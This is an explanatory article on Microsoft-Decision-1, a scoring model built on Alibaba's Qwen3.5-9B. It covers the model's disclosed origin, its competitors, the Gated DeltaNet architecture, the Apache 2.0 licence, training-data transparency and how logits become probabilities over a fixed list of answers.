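# Microsoft-Decision-1 and its construction on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 model

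## What Microsoft released and what it said about the model's origin

Microsoft-Decision-1 is an artificial-intelligence model that chooses from a list of possible answers. A program sends it a situation, a question and the list, and the model returns a probability for each answer rather than writing text. Microsoft released it on 9 October 2026. The company made it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download and use.

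Microsoft disclosed the model's origin itself on the day of the launch. Achint Srivastava, a vice-president of software engineering in the company's Office of the CTO, wrote in the announcement, *Microsoft-Decision-1* (2026), that the company had "post trained Qwen3.5-9B for fast, single-pass decision scoring" and would "soon rebase it on other models", including its own Microsoft AI (MAI) family and OpenAI's. Within six weeks of the launch, on 18 November, *Introducing Microsoft-Decision-1.1* (Microsoft, 2026) announced a successor based on Google's Gemma 4.

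### The terms in the announcement

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How it processes them depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Qwen3.5-9B has about nine billion weights, hence the "9B" in its name. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and a large enough computer can run it without the developer's involvement, so many developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3.5-9B, which makes it an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model can still keep the training data and code private, so outsiders can run and alter the model without knowing what it learned from.

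Training a model from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing power, so many developers start from an existing one, called the base model. Training the base model further to give it a particular skill or manner is called post-training. This changes the weights but keeps most of what the model already knows. A model that sorts customer complaints, for example, needs that knowledge to understand them. Microsoft relied largely on Alibaba's training for that understanding and added the scoring. "Single-pass" means that an input runs through the model once to produce the scores, whereas a model that generates text needs another run for each new token.

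Rebasing the product means repeating Microsoft's part of the work on a different base model. If the request and reply format stays the same, customers do not need to rewrite their software, though the answers they get may change.

### What a decision model is for

In an example from Microsoft, a customer writes to a support service, "I was charged twice for my subscription," and the software has to choose between billing, technical support and account management before anyone drafts a reply. A decision model might give billing a probability of 0.94, account management 0.04 and technical support 0.02, and the program would send the message to billing. The developer can add a rule that sends a message to a person if the highest probability is below, say, 0.8.

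A chatbot can do the same job, though Vesa Nopanen, a blogger who deployed Microsoft-Decision-1 soon after its release, compared using a large general model for such choices to "hiring a novelist to sort your mail". A chatbot answers in generated text, so the program must find the team's name in that text and handle the occasional reply that names two teams or contains a question instead. Generating text also takes time, which adds up in an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps. Srivastava calculates that an extra 100 milliseconds on each of 20 consecutive decisions delays the job by two seconds.

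As Nopanen (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry*, explains, the model takes three kinds of question:

- A yes/no question, such as whether a reply promises the customer a refund, returns one probability between 0 and 1.
- A multiple-choice question returns the selected option along with a probability for every option.
- A rating places the input on an ordered scale, for instance an incident's severity from cosmetic to critical.

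One request can contain several questions about the same input, such as where to route a ticket, how urgent it is and whether the customer has written before. The developer can also include "cannot tell" as an option. Without it, the model has to divide its probability among answers that may all be wrong.

Microsoft's Xbox researchers used the model to sort more than 10,000 pieces of player feedback into predefined themes, and its Copilot team used it to judge the quality of chat and agent responses, according to Kim and Qardahji (2026) in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*. Their post also introduces a related use for customers, in which the model marks other AI systems' output as pass or fail.

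### Jev and the models that followed it

The present wave of general-purpose decision models, which take any question and any list of answers without new training, began in September 2026 with Jev, from the start-up TypeSafe AI. Its founder, Diogo Almeida, previously worked at OpenAI on the methods that made language models follow instructions, research that led to ChatGPT. Almeida's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), is dated 14 September, while AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) dates the early-access release to 15 September.

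Almeida argues that models have been very good at chat for years but have automated little because they don't reliably show when they might be wrong. A model that gets a task right 95% of the time without doing so cannot take the task over. If it routes 100 tickets and gets five wrong, somebody still has to check all 100. If it also gives probabilities that match how often it is right, a person can check only the doubtful tickets. The argument is good, but it depends on that match, known as calibration, because tickets the model misroutes with high confidence would go unchecked.

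The post's boldest claim, that Jev "can't" hallucinate, calls for the same caution. Jev can only return answers from a list the developer fixed beforehand, but it can still pick the wrong one. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) adds that decision models can inherit mistakes from the larger models that developers use to train or evaluate them. In TypeSafe's own customer-support example, as AI Engineer describes it, Jev only estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit.

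Competitors appeared within weeks. By 12 October, *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), a post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, listed several. Liquid AI had released d1, which accepts requests in Jev's format, and an open-weight version, d1-3B. OpenAI had presented its own service, Decisions, at its DevDay conference, and open-source developers had produced dozens of imitations. Perplexity, H2O.ai and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare also had decision models, according to Dong's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *微软新模型底座是阿里Qwen，超六成决策模型都基于Qwen开发*.

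Microsoft made its product easy to swap with Jev. Requests to both have the same two parts, a "state" that describes the situation and a list of "questions", and the question types have the same names as TypeSafe's, including "noul" for a yes/no question. PyTorchKR notes that the last part of the web address where programs send their requests is also the same. A company that had written software for Jev could therefore try Microsoft's model, and switch back, with few changes.

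Microsoft also sells OpenAI's competing service on the same platform, so customers can choose between a decision model with a Chinese base and an American alternative. Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) documents a version of that service that runs on gpt-6-luna and accepts images as well as text.

### The product and its stated limits

That platform is Microsoft Foundry, the company's cloud service for buying, running and adapting AI models. Its catalogue lists Microsoft as the publisher of Microsoft-Decision-1. The model takes text and returns JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read directly. A request can hold up to 32,768 tokens, or very roughly 25,000 English words. Microsoft's *FW-Qwen3.5-9B*, the catalogue entry for a plain copy of Qwen hosted by Fireworks, describes the base model as able to process images as well as text and to hold 262,144 tokens, eight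 times as many.

Microsoft has not released the weights of its version, as PyTorchKR points out. Researchers can download and inspect Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, but they can study Microsoft's changes only by sending questions to its model and examining the scores it returns.

Customers can also reach the model through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. Microsoft has described the model's release status inconsistently. Its catalogue listed the model as "Generally Available" when Nopanen looked in October, but Kim and Qardahji wrote for Microsoft in November that it had been in public preview since 9 October.

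A customer in Europe can choose where the processing happens. Using a Swedish account, Nopanen found one option that keeps it within a European data zone and another that allows any Azure region that supports the model. Microsoft optimised the model for English and evaluated it in more than 20 other languages, but not in Finnish or Swedish. The base model covers far more languages, but that does not guarantee that Microsoft-Decision-1's probabilities are reliable in all of them. Nopanen advises Nordic customers to test the model on their own data first.

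Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* that Microsoft did not design the model for conversation, translation, summarising or open-ended writing. The company also tells developers to check the model and their cutoffs on examples typical of the intended use. A cutoff such as the 0.8 in the support-ticket example may work for billing complaints but be too lax for checking whether an agent should delete a file.

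In the model card, which sets out the product's intended uses and limits, Microsoft warns against making the model the sole decision-maker on employment, credit, housing, healthcare or legal rights. Another reason for caution, besides the risk of error, is that a decision model gives a number with no explanation, so someone refused a loan would not learn why from it. A human reviewer who sees only that number is little better able to explain the decision, so human review helps only if the reviewer also looks at the case itself.

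### What Microsoft disclosed and what the press added

Srivastava named Qwen3.5-9B as the base model but did not mention Alibaba in that sentence. Kim and Qardahji also left out Alibaba's name in November when they wrote that the model was "built on Qwen3.5-9B and post-trained by Microsoft". Most AI developers know that Alibaba makes Qwen, but a manager who approves software purchases may not, and would not learn from either sentence that the base model is Chinese.

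Others stated the connection to Alibaba plainly within days. Nopanen called the base "Alibaba's open-weight" model, and *Microsoft lanza Microsoft-Decision-1, un modelo basado en Qwen que toma decisiones* (2026), from the Spanish news agency Europa Press, named Alibaba in its opening sentence. Chinese outlets treated the connection as the main news. The headline of *微软基于阿里Qwen推出全新决策模型* (2026), on the portal Sina (新浪网), translates as "Microsoft launches new decision model based on Alibaba's Qwen".

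Dong also presents Microsoft's choice as part of a pattern. According to Dong, 84 of the 129 open-source decision-model projects on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, build on Qwen (65%). Dong attributes the count only to unnamed statistics, and it doesn't measure how many people use the projects. The same passage includes Microsoft's product among the well-known models built on Qwen, although Microsoft has not released its weights. Even as a rough figure, the count helps explain how so many competitors could appear within a month of Jev. TypeSafe had spent two years on what Almeida describes as a new architecture and training method, whereas a developer who starts from Qwen already has a model that reads well and only has to add the scoring.

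The Chinese reports also disagree on the date. Dong says Microsoft launched the model on 12 October, perhaps because the news item carried by 新浪网 has that dateline. The announcement is dated 9 October, and Yang (2026), in *微软推出 Microsoft-Decision-1 决策模型，基于 Qwen3.5-9B*, reported that date the next morning. Wallstreetcn itself had published a story about the launch earlier, on 10 October.

Microsoft seems to have revised the announcement between 9 and 12 October. The version of 9 October said the model would be available on OpenRouter "soon" and named Quyet-1.0-Large as the next-fastest model, 4.5 times slower than Microsoft's. By 12 October, Pogorelec and Europa Press were reporting that the next-fastest was H2O-Lightning-4B, 2.5 times slower. Both reports still gave the same account of the model's origin, naming Qwen3.5-9B as the base and mentioning the plan to move to models from Microsoft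 AI and OpenAI.

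## Qwen3.5-9B: its design and its licence

Alibaba began releasing the Qwen3.5 family in February 2026, eight months before Microsoft's launch. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* introduced the first model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for each token. A medium-sized series followed, and the small series, which includes Qwen3.5-9B, came about a week later, according to VentureBeat.

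Qwen3.5-9B appears to use all its weights on every forward pass (one run of an input through the model). The largest models instead save computation with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights. The model card from Alibaba's Qwen team mentions mixture of experts in its opening highlights, but that passage describes the family, and the specifications for the 9-billion-parameter model list no experts. Microsoft, which also offers the mid-sized Qwen3.5-27B to Foundry customers, says that model uses all its weights on every pass, which makes its response time more predictable.

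According to its model card, Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers and a vision encoder, which converts images into a form the rest of the model can process alongside text. Developers can extend the model's input limit from 262,144 tokens to about a million. The files in Qwen's public repository total 19.3 gigabytes, small enough for a single data-centre graphics processor.

VentureBeat reports that the 9B model scored 81.2 on MMMLU, a test of knowledge in many languages, compared with 78.2 for OpenAI's much larger open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. This result is encouraging for a product that has to understand what customers write. The model's score of 83.2 on problems from a Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament matters less here, because models usually reach such scores by writing out long calculations before they answer, and Microsoft-Decision-1 doesn't write any text.

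### How the model reads an input

Qwen3.5-9B turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, which its 32 layers revise in turn. Each layer has two parts. The first lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, and the second, a feed-forward network, processes each token on its own. For the first part, eight layers use attention, the standard method in language models, and the other 24 use a newer method, Gated DeltaNet. One attention layer follows every three Gated DeltaNet layers.

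An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each a list of numbers. The query describes the information to look for, the key is a label to match it against, and the value holds the information itself. When the model processes "twice" in "I was charged twice", the layer compares the query of "twice" with the keys of all the words so far. It converts the match scores into percentages and adds up the values in those proportions. If "charged" matches best, its value contributes the most to the result.

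The thousandth token in an input needs a thousand of these comparisons, including one with itself, and a whole input of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

A Gated DeltaNet layer doesn't go back over the earlier tokens. It keeps a running summary of fixed size, the state, and updates it once for each token, so ten times as much text takes only about ten times as much work. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, give the update rule as:

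$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(\alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $S_t$ is the state after token number $t$, and $S_{t-1}$ is the state just before it. In Qwen3.5-9B a state is a grid of 128 by 128 numbers, and each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 of them.
- $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value, each a column of 128 numbers. The layer scales the key so that its length is 1.
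- $k_t^{\top}$ is the same key written as a row. Multiplying a column by a row produces a grid of the same shape as the state.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged.
- $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the layer keeps.
- $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer writes the new value.

The layer recomputes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ for each token. It reads from the state $S_t$ by multiplying it by the token's query $q_t$, which gives the output $o_t = S_t q_t$ (*Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, 2026).

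The rule is easier to follow in a rearranged form:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\left(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t\right)k_t^{\top}$$

The layer first fades the old state by the factor $\alpha_t$. It then looks up the value that the faded state holds under the new key, subtracts it from the new value, and adds a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference to the state under that key. In the layer's name, "gate" refers to the fading and "delta" to the difference.

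Suppose values are single numbers. The state returns 10 for some key, and a new token brings the value 20 under the same key. With $\alpha_t$ at 0.9 and $\beta_t$ at 0.5, the stored 10 first fades to 9. The layer then adds half the difference between 9 and 20, so the key now returns 14.5. A 10 stored under a completely unrelated key would only fade to 9. If $\alpha_t$ is close to 0, the layer clears nearly everything, which is useful when a text changes subject.

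A later design, *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), replaces the single $\beta_t$ with separate controls for erasing and for writing.

### Why Alibaba mixes the two methods

The state's fixed size reduces the computing resources needed for long inputs but limits what the layer can remember. A grid with 128 columns has room for at most 128 keys that don't overlap. Yang and colleagues explain that beyond this limit, stored items start to collide and the layer can no longer retrieve them exactly. In one of their experiments, a 1.3-billion-weight model with only Gated DeltaNet layers had to recall a number hidden in a long essay. It succeeded 92.2% of the time at 4,000 tokens but 29.6% at 8,000, although 8,000 was also twice its training length.

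Adding some attention largely solves the problem. On six tests of finding information in real documents, the pure Gated DeltaNet model averaged 30.6% and a conventional attention model 37.0%, while two models that combined the methods averaged 39.0% and 40.1%. These were small models that read at most 2,000 tokens. Their attention covered only a window of recent text, whereas Qwen's attention layers cover the whole input. The results support mixing the two methods but don't show that three to one is the best ratio.

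Exact recall matters in a decision product. For example, to judge whether a reply promises a refund of more than 100 dollars, a model has to find the amount, which a compressed summary of the conversation may have lost. The last of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers is an attention layer, so the model can still access every token just before it produces its output.

The mixture also makes the model harder to inspect. In an attention layer, researchers can see how much weight each earlier token received, an imperfect but useful clue to what influenced an answer. Gated DeltaNet layers have no such weights, as *TokenGate* (2026) notes in adapting a smaller Qwen3.5 model to skip unimportant tokens. Each state blends everything the layer has read, and researchers cannot separate out a single token.

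### What the design saves on a decision request

BestHub's *Inside Qwen3.5*, a summary of the launch post, reports that the new design lets Qwen3.5 generate text up to 19 times faster than Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-Max on very long inputs. Microsoft-Decision-1 cannot benefit from this speedup because it generates no text. It spends its time processing its input, and how much time the design saves there depends heavily on the input's length.

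Judging roughly from the dimensions on the model card, a version of the model with attention in every layer would need about 40% more arithmetic for a request of 32,768 tokens, the longest that Microsoft accepts. Reading one token takes about 14 billion arithmetic operations in the layers' weights, whatever the length of the input. In a request of 32,768 tokens, comparisons between tokens add an average of about 270 million operations per token in each attention layer. The model's eight attention layers add about 2 billion, and 32 would add almost 9 billion.

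For a request of 1,000 tokens, the same estimate gives a difference of 1 or 2%. The hybrid design therefore saves almost nothing when a company sorts short support tickets, but it saves a good deal when the input is a long contract or an agent's full history. At 262,144 tokens the all-attention version would need about 2.7 times as much arithmetic, but Microsoft's customers cannot send inputs that long.

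The hybrid design also saves memory. An attention layer in Qwen3.5-9B stores 2,048 numbers per token for later tokens to use, whereas a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 524,000 numbers however long the input is. The Gated DeltaNet layer therefore stores less once the input exceeds 256 tokens. A service can use the saved memory to process more requests at once.

### Two versions under nearly the same name

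Alibaba publishes two versions, or checkpoints, of the 9-billion-parameter model. Qwen3.5-9B-Base is pre-trained but was saved before Alibaba taught the model to follow instructions. It continues a text plausibly, and its model card recommends it for further training and research, "not direct interaction". Qwen3.5-9B has had the instruction training, and its card lists the same size and layer pattern as the base version.

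The name Microsoft gives, Qwen3.5-9B, is exactly that of the instruction-trained version. Microsoft's catalogue also lists an unmodified copy of Qwen3.5-9B and describes it as "post-trained", which suggests the same version. But developers also use "Qwen3.5-9B" loosely for either version, and Srivastava's phrase "post trained Qwen3.5-9B" could naturally describe work on either one.

The choice of version affects how much Microsoft had to teach the model. The instruction-trained version can already follow a request such as "choose one of these three teams", so Microsoft could focus on turning its answers into scores. It also retains whatever Alibaba taught it about how to respond, including on sensitive subjects. The pre-trained version has less of that behaviour to undo but needs more training before it treats a question as something to answer.

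The format of a request would not be enough to tell which version of Qwen3.5-9B Microsoft used, because Alibaba trained even the Base version on the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. It did so to let developers adapt the model efficiently with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Microsoft doesn't specify in its description whether it used such a method or changed all the weights, or whether it kept the vision encoder.

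### What Microsoft left out

The product exposes much less than its base model can do:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Microsoft-Decision-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text and images | Text |
| Longest input | 262,144 tokens, extensible to about 1 million | 32,768 tokens |
| Languages | 201 languages and dialects | Optimised for English, evaluated in more than 20 others |
| Output | Generated text | Probabilities and ratings |
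| Weights | Public | Private |

Some of these cuts were probably made to reduce testing. A company that sells probabilities has to check that they are reliable, and images, very long documents and each additional language would need separate checks. The shorter limit also keeps the slowest requests from taking too long. Customers with other kinds of input have to work around these limits. A retailer that wants to judge photographs of damaged parcels, for example, needs a different service or a second model that first describes the pictures in words.

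The gap in languages may be smaller than it looks, because Alibaba counts generously. It raised its count from 119 in the previous generation, Qwen3, with additions including Hawaiian and Fijian. In the Hugging Face commentary *Qwen3.5*, Labonne calls this the broadest coverage of any open model he knows of, but warns that Qwen uses "support" loosely and that quality in less common languages is uncertain.

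Qwen3.5's larger vocabulary helps with languages other than English. BestHub reports that Alibaba expanded it from about 150,000 tokens to 250,000, which makes text encoding 10% to 60% more efficient, depending on the language. If Microsoft kept that vocabulary, more text fits within Microsoft-Decision-1's 32,768-token limit.

### What Alibaba discloses about the training

Alibaba publishes the finished weights but describes the training data only in general terms, without naming the websites, books or datasets it used. In the Qwen3.5 release, the company mentions trillions of tokens of text, images and video, including science and reasoning material. According to BestHub, Alibaba also increased the share of Chinese, multilingual and scientific data and filtered the material more strictly.

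The most detailed outside assessment, the December 2025 *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, covers the previous generation, Qwen3. It gave Alibaba a point on only three of 20 questions about data. Two were for naming the models that produced artificial training text and explaining what that text was for, and the third was for disclosing the total amount of data, 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba received no points for disclosure about its web crawling, the public datasets it used, the data it licensed or the working conditions of the people who labelled data. It had listed the languages Qwen3 supports but not how much of the data was in each.

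Stanford CRFM also found no training code and no figure for the computing power used. The scores may not apply to Qwen3.5, but Alibaba has published only a brief account of the newer data, so there is little reason to expect much better scores.

Alibaba relied heavily on other Qwen models to train Qwen3. According to the technical documentation that Stanford CRFM quotes, an earlier model extracted text from large numbers of PDF-like documents, and specialised mathematics and coding models wrote new training material. Alibaba also trained the smaller Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. If it made Qwen3.5-9B in a similar way, Microsoft-Decision-1 was also trained indirectly on the outputs of several older Qwen models.

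Srivastava writes that Microsoft kept its test benchmarks out of training, but because of the missing information, the company can vouch only for the training it did itself. If Alibaba's trillions of training tokens included questions from a public benchmark, the model may have been trained on them before Microsoft downloaded it.

In its Foundry catalogue, Microsoft advertises the latest Microsoft AI models as trained from scratch on commercially licensed data, without distillation, and promises customers "a clean lineage". Microsoft-Decision-1 is listed on the same page, but Microsoft cannot make that promise for it because Alibaba trained the base model on undisclosed data.

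### What the Apache licence allows

The repository lists Qwen3.5-9B's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard licence that the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004 for ordinary software. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change and distribute the work worldwide, including commercially, without paying royalties. Microsoft therefore owes Alibaba no fee under the licence, however much it earns from the product. The same terms apply to businesses of any size, whereas Meta's Llama 3 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

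The copyright permission is irrevocable. Alibaba could choose stricter terms for its next model or remove Qwen3.5-9B from its website, but a company that has saved a copy of the files could go on using them as long as it kept to the licence terms. The licence also covers any Alibaba patents that the model itself would infringe, but a company loses this patent protection if it files a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent.

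Most of the obligations apply to those who pass on copies, whether of the original or of a modified version. They must:

- give each recipient a copy of the licence;
- mark the files they have changed;
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices that still apply;
- pass on the attributions in the "NOTICE" file, if the original came with one.

Apache 2.0 lets anyone modify the weights and distribute the result under their own terms without publishing their changes, provided they meet the licence's conditions for the original material. If Microsoft had released the weights of its decision model, it would have had to include the licence and the notices but could still have kept its training data and methods secret.

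Microsoft sells access to a hosted service and does not release the weights. Returning an answer does not distribute a copy of the model, so the conditions on distribution don't apply. The same is true for customers who connect through OpenRouter, as long as it only passes requests along. Some software licences do place conditions on hosted services. The GNU Affero General Public License, for instance, requires anyone who runs a modified program as a network service to offer its users the source code.

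If Microsoft let customers install the model on their own servers, or gave the weights to another cloud provider to host, it would be distributing copies and would have to meet the licence's conditions. These are light and would hardly hinder either arrangement.

The licence therefore did not oblige Microsoft to name Qwen in its announcement. It lets others use Alibaba's trademarks to describe where the work came from, but not to brand their own products. Microsoft could describe a model as "built on Qwen3.5-9B", but would need Alibaba's consent to name a product "Microsoft Qwen".

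The Apache licence provides the model as is, without a warranty, and largely excludes Alibaba's liability for damage from its use. Microsoft therefore has to find and fix any faults in the base model, and it bears the risk of any guarantee it gives its own customers. Alibaba also cannot grant rights that belong to other people. If an author showed that Qwen3.5's training had infringed the copyright in a book, the licence would not settle that claim. Because Alibaba does not disclose its training sources, Microsoft has no good way to estimate how likely such a claim is.

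## How a text generator is made to return a probability for each answer

Microsoft's documentation for the model, as reproduced by PyTorchKR, includes the support ticket "The API returns 500 on every call." An API lets one program use another, and 500 is the standard web code for a server fault, so the ticket should go to engineering rather than to billing or general support. The ticket doesn't mention engineering or an error, and out of context 500 could be a sum of money. Qwen3.5-9B would normally reply with a sentence, but Microsoft needed it to return three probabilities, one for each destination.

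### Writing an answer and scoring one

After an input passes through all 32 layers, each of its tokens has a final list of 4,096 numbers. To continue the text, the model uses only the last token's list, which can include information from all the tokens before it. The vocabulary layer stores a row of 4,096 numbers for each of the roughly 250,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It multiplies the last token's list by each row, number by number, and adds up the products. Each total is the logit for that row's token, a raw score for how well the token would continue the text.

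A chatbot's software turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The reply "Engineering should handle this, because code 500 means a server fault" takes about a dozen tokens, with one pass for each. The later passes need little computation because the server stores its results for the earlier tokens, but they have to run one after another. The input tokens are all available from the start, so a graphics processor can work on many of them at once.

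Scoring ends after the first pass, when the software compares the logits of the permitted answers instead of picking a token to write. A chatbot computes the same kind of logits before its first word, so a single-letter reply would take about as much computation. The saving comes from not generating the rest of the reply, which is often long. When Kim and Qardahji had chat models grade other systems' output, the models wrote 170 to 440 tokens per call, while Microsoft-Decision-1 returned about two. Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, put the cost of a call to a decision model at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost of a call to a generative model of the same size.

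A programmer can turn a decision model back into a chatbot by restoring the loop. Kyle Pena did this with Jev by repeatedly asking it which symbol should come next in the reply. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, calls the result "terrible", which is unsurprising because TypeSafe trained Jev to judge text rather than write it.

### From logits to probabilities

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a permitted answer $i$ with the logit $z_i$, the probability is:

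$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $A$ is the list of permitted answers and $e$ is about 2.718.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ticket produces logits of 4.0 for engineering, 1.5 for support and 0.5 for billing. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, which add up to 60.7. Dividing each by the total gives engineering a probability of 0.90, support 0.07 and billing 0.03. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 100 to all three logits would leave the probabilities the same.

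A chatbot applies the same formula to its whole vocabulary. Applying it only to the permitted answers gives the same result as computing the full probabilities, discarding every other token and scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. Without this restriction, the probabilities would be hard to use, because a model trained to chat assigns much of its probability to opening words such as "The" or "Based".

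The scaling also hides how much of the full probability the three teams held between them. Whether they held 50% or only 0.5%, the result could be 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A question that makes no sense for the input can therefore still get a confident-looking answer.

Some decision models divide every logit by a constant, the temperature, before they apply the formula. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) lists a temperature of 2.30 for Kev-9B, an open-weight imitation of Jev. A temperature of 2 would turn the ticket's probabilities into 0.68, 0.20 and 0.12. The order of the answers stays the same but the highest probability falls, so developers use the temperature to correct overconfidence.

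### Reading the labels of the options

The simplest way to get one logit per answer is to list the options in the prompt, label them A, B and C, and read the logits of those three letters where the reply would begin. Each label should be a single token, because one pass gives logits only for the next token. Rafe and Das describe two open-weight models that work in roughly this way. One, decider-2b, uses letters and is built on the smaller Qwen3.5-2B-Base. The other, Nimble-9B, uses one-token answer codes and is built on Qwen3.5-9B itself.

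Even a one-word label can often be written as any of several tokens. In many vocabularies, "True", "true", "TRUE" and the same spellings with a space in front are separate tokens, and a model may split its probability among them. The system in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which checks statements about images, adds up the probabilities of these variants before it compares "true" with "false". Its developers found this faster than generating and interpreting text, and the time saved let them use a larger model.

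A label's own associations can also affect the model's choice. Rafe and Das cite earlier research in which language models favoured particular option labels whatever the options were, and a study in which Sun and colleagues found that a decision model can follow an option's name instead of its description. At a company where the team called "support" handles outages, for instance, the name could lead the model to send the 500 ticket to the wrong team even if the description is accurate. Rafe and Das kept such effects out of their main comparison by renaming the options o1, o2 and so on and leaving the descriptions unchanged, which a customer can also do.

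### Scoring whole answers

Another method does without labels and asks how probable the full text of each answer would be as a continuation of the input. If an answer $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$ and $x$ is the input, its score is:

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, but it avoids extremely small numbers.

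The sum favours short answers, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each token in the six-token answer "send the customer a replacement part" has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.016. The one-token answer "refund", with a probability of only 0.05, would be about three times as probable.

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes this penalty, and in the example it gives the longer answer a much higher score. But it can favour long answers, because nearly certain tokens, such as "Exchange" after "New York Stock", raise the average without making the answer more likely to be right. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares several of these scores with label reading and finds that a model's predictions depend on the choice of method.

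Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, identified a further problem. If the right answer is "computer" but the model would more naturally write "PC", much of the probability goes to a string that isn't on the list, and a wrong option may win. Their remedy compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability in a general prompt for the same kind of task:

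$$\text{score}(a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a \mid \text{task prompt})}$$

An answer then scores well if the question makes it more likely than usual, even if it is a rare phrase. This scoring method improved results across the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models tested, but it requires an extra calculation for every answer.

Scoring whole answers requires a separate continuation of the prompt for each answer. In a model that uses only attention, an engineer can put all the answers into one long input and mask attention between them. This is harder with Qwen3.5-9B because its Gated DeltaNet layers keep a running state that would carry information from one answer into the next. The software would have to copy the state at the end of the prompt and process each answer from its own copy.

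### Replacing the vocabulary layer with a scoring head

A developer can also replace the vocabulary layer with a small scoring head trained to produce one logit per option. Ordinary text classifiers have long used heads with a fixed output for each category, so the owner of a classifier trained on three teams must retrain it when the company adds a fourth. In a general-purpose decision model, by contrast, the question and the permitted answers are part of the input, as *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) points out. The head therefore has to compute a score from the option's text rather than keep a fixed output for "billing".

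A pointer head does this by comparing two places in the input. In a common form, the logit of option $k$ is:

$$z_k = (W_q h_q)^{\top}(W_o h_k)$$

Here $h_q$ is the final list of numbers at the end of the question and $h_k$ is the list at option $k$. The developer trains the two grids of weights, $W_q$ and $W_o$. The comparison resembles how an attention layer matches queries and keys. Kev-9B adds a pointer head and a small LoRA adapter to Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

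Laya, another open-weight model, puts a marker token at each option and computes a score there. It is an encoder, a model in which each token can draw on the text both before and after it. Its English version reserves only 192 tokens for the text of the options. When Rafe and Das sent it 800 requests, each with a list of 150 customer intentions, it rejected all of them because the list was too long.

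Label reading resembles a scoring head because a label's logit is itself a comparison, between the final list of numbers and one stored row of the vocabulary layer. Reading three labels uses three of the 250,000 rows, which Alibaba trained. A scoring head instead derives its comparison from the options, using weights that the developer trains. this-that-model-1.0 falls between the two approaches and compares its final numbers with the stored representation of each option's label.

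A new head doesn't need a one-token label for every option, and training can teach it to rely on the descriptions. These are better reasons to use one than speed, since it saves hardly any time. The vocabulary layer has about a billion weights but runs only once per answer, while the 32 layers process every token of the input. For a request of 1,000 tokens, the vocabulary layer accounts for about 0.01% of the arithmetic.

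### Whether the options affect one another

If support closes for the night, a program may leave it off the list. If the logits stay the same, the formula would raise the probability of engineering from 0.90 to 0.97 and leave billing at 0.03. The logits will stay the same only if the model scores each option separately. If the software writes the whole list into the prompt, removing one option changes the text the model reads and may change every score.

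Li and Chen describe decision models in general as scoring each option with an independent head. They tested this idea on six families of open-weight models by using one pass over the full list of options to predict how accurate each model would be with a shorter list. The prediction was exact for a family called Open-Jev when only the list changed. For the others, it was off by up to 4.2 percentage points in the main comparison, so the scores are only approximately independent in most of these models. The way the models are built may explain this. Rafe and Das describe decider-2b, one of the six, as reading option letters, which mean nothing unless the lettered list is in the prompt.

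The ranking of the remaining options remained much more reliable than their probabilities. Li and Chen's predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 1.33 points when they used the ranking and 21 points when they used the probabilities. A developer who shortens a list can usually trust the old order but should set any cutoff again.

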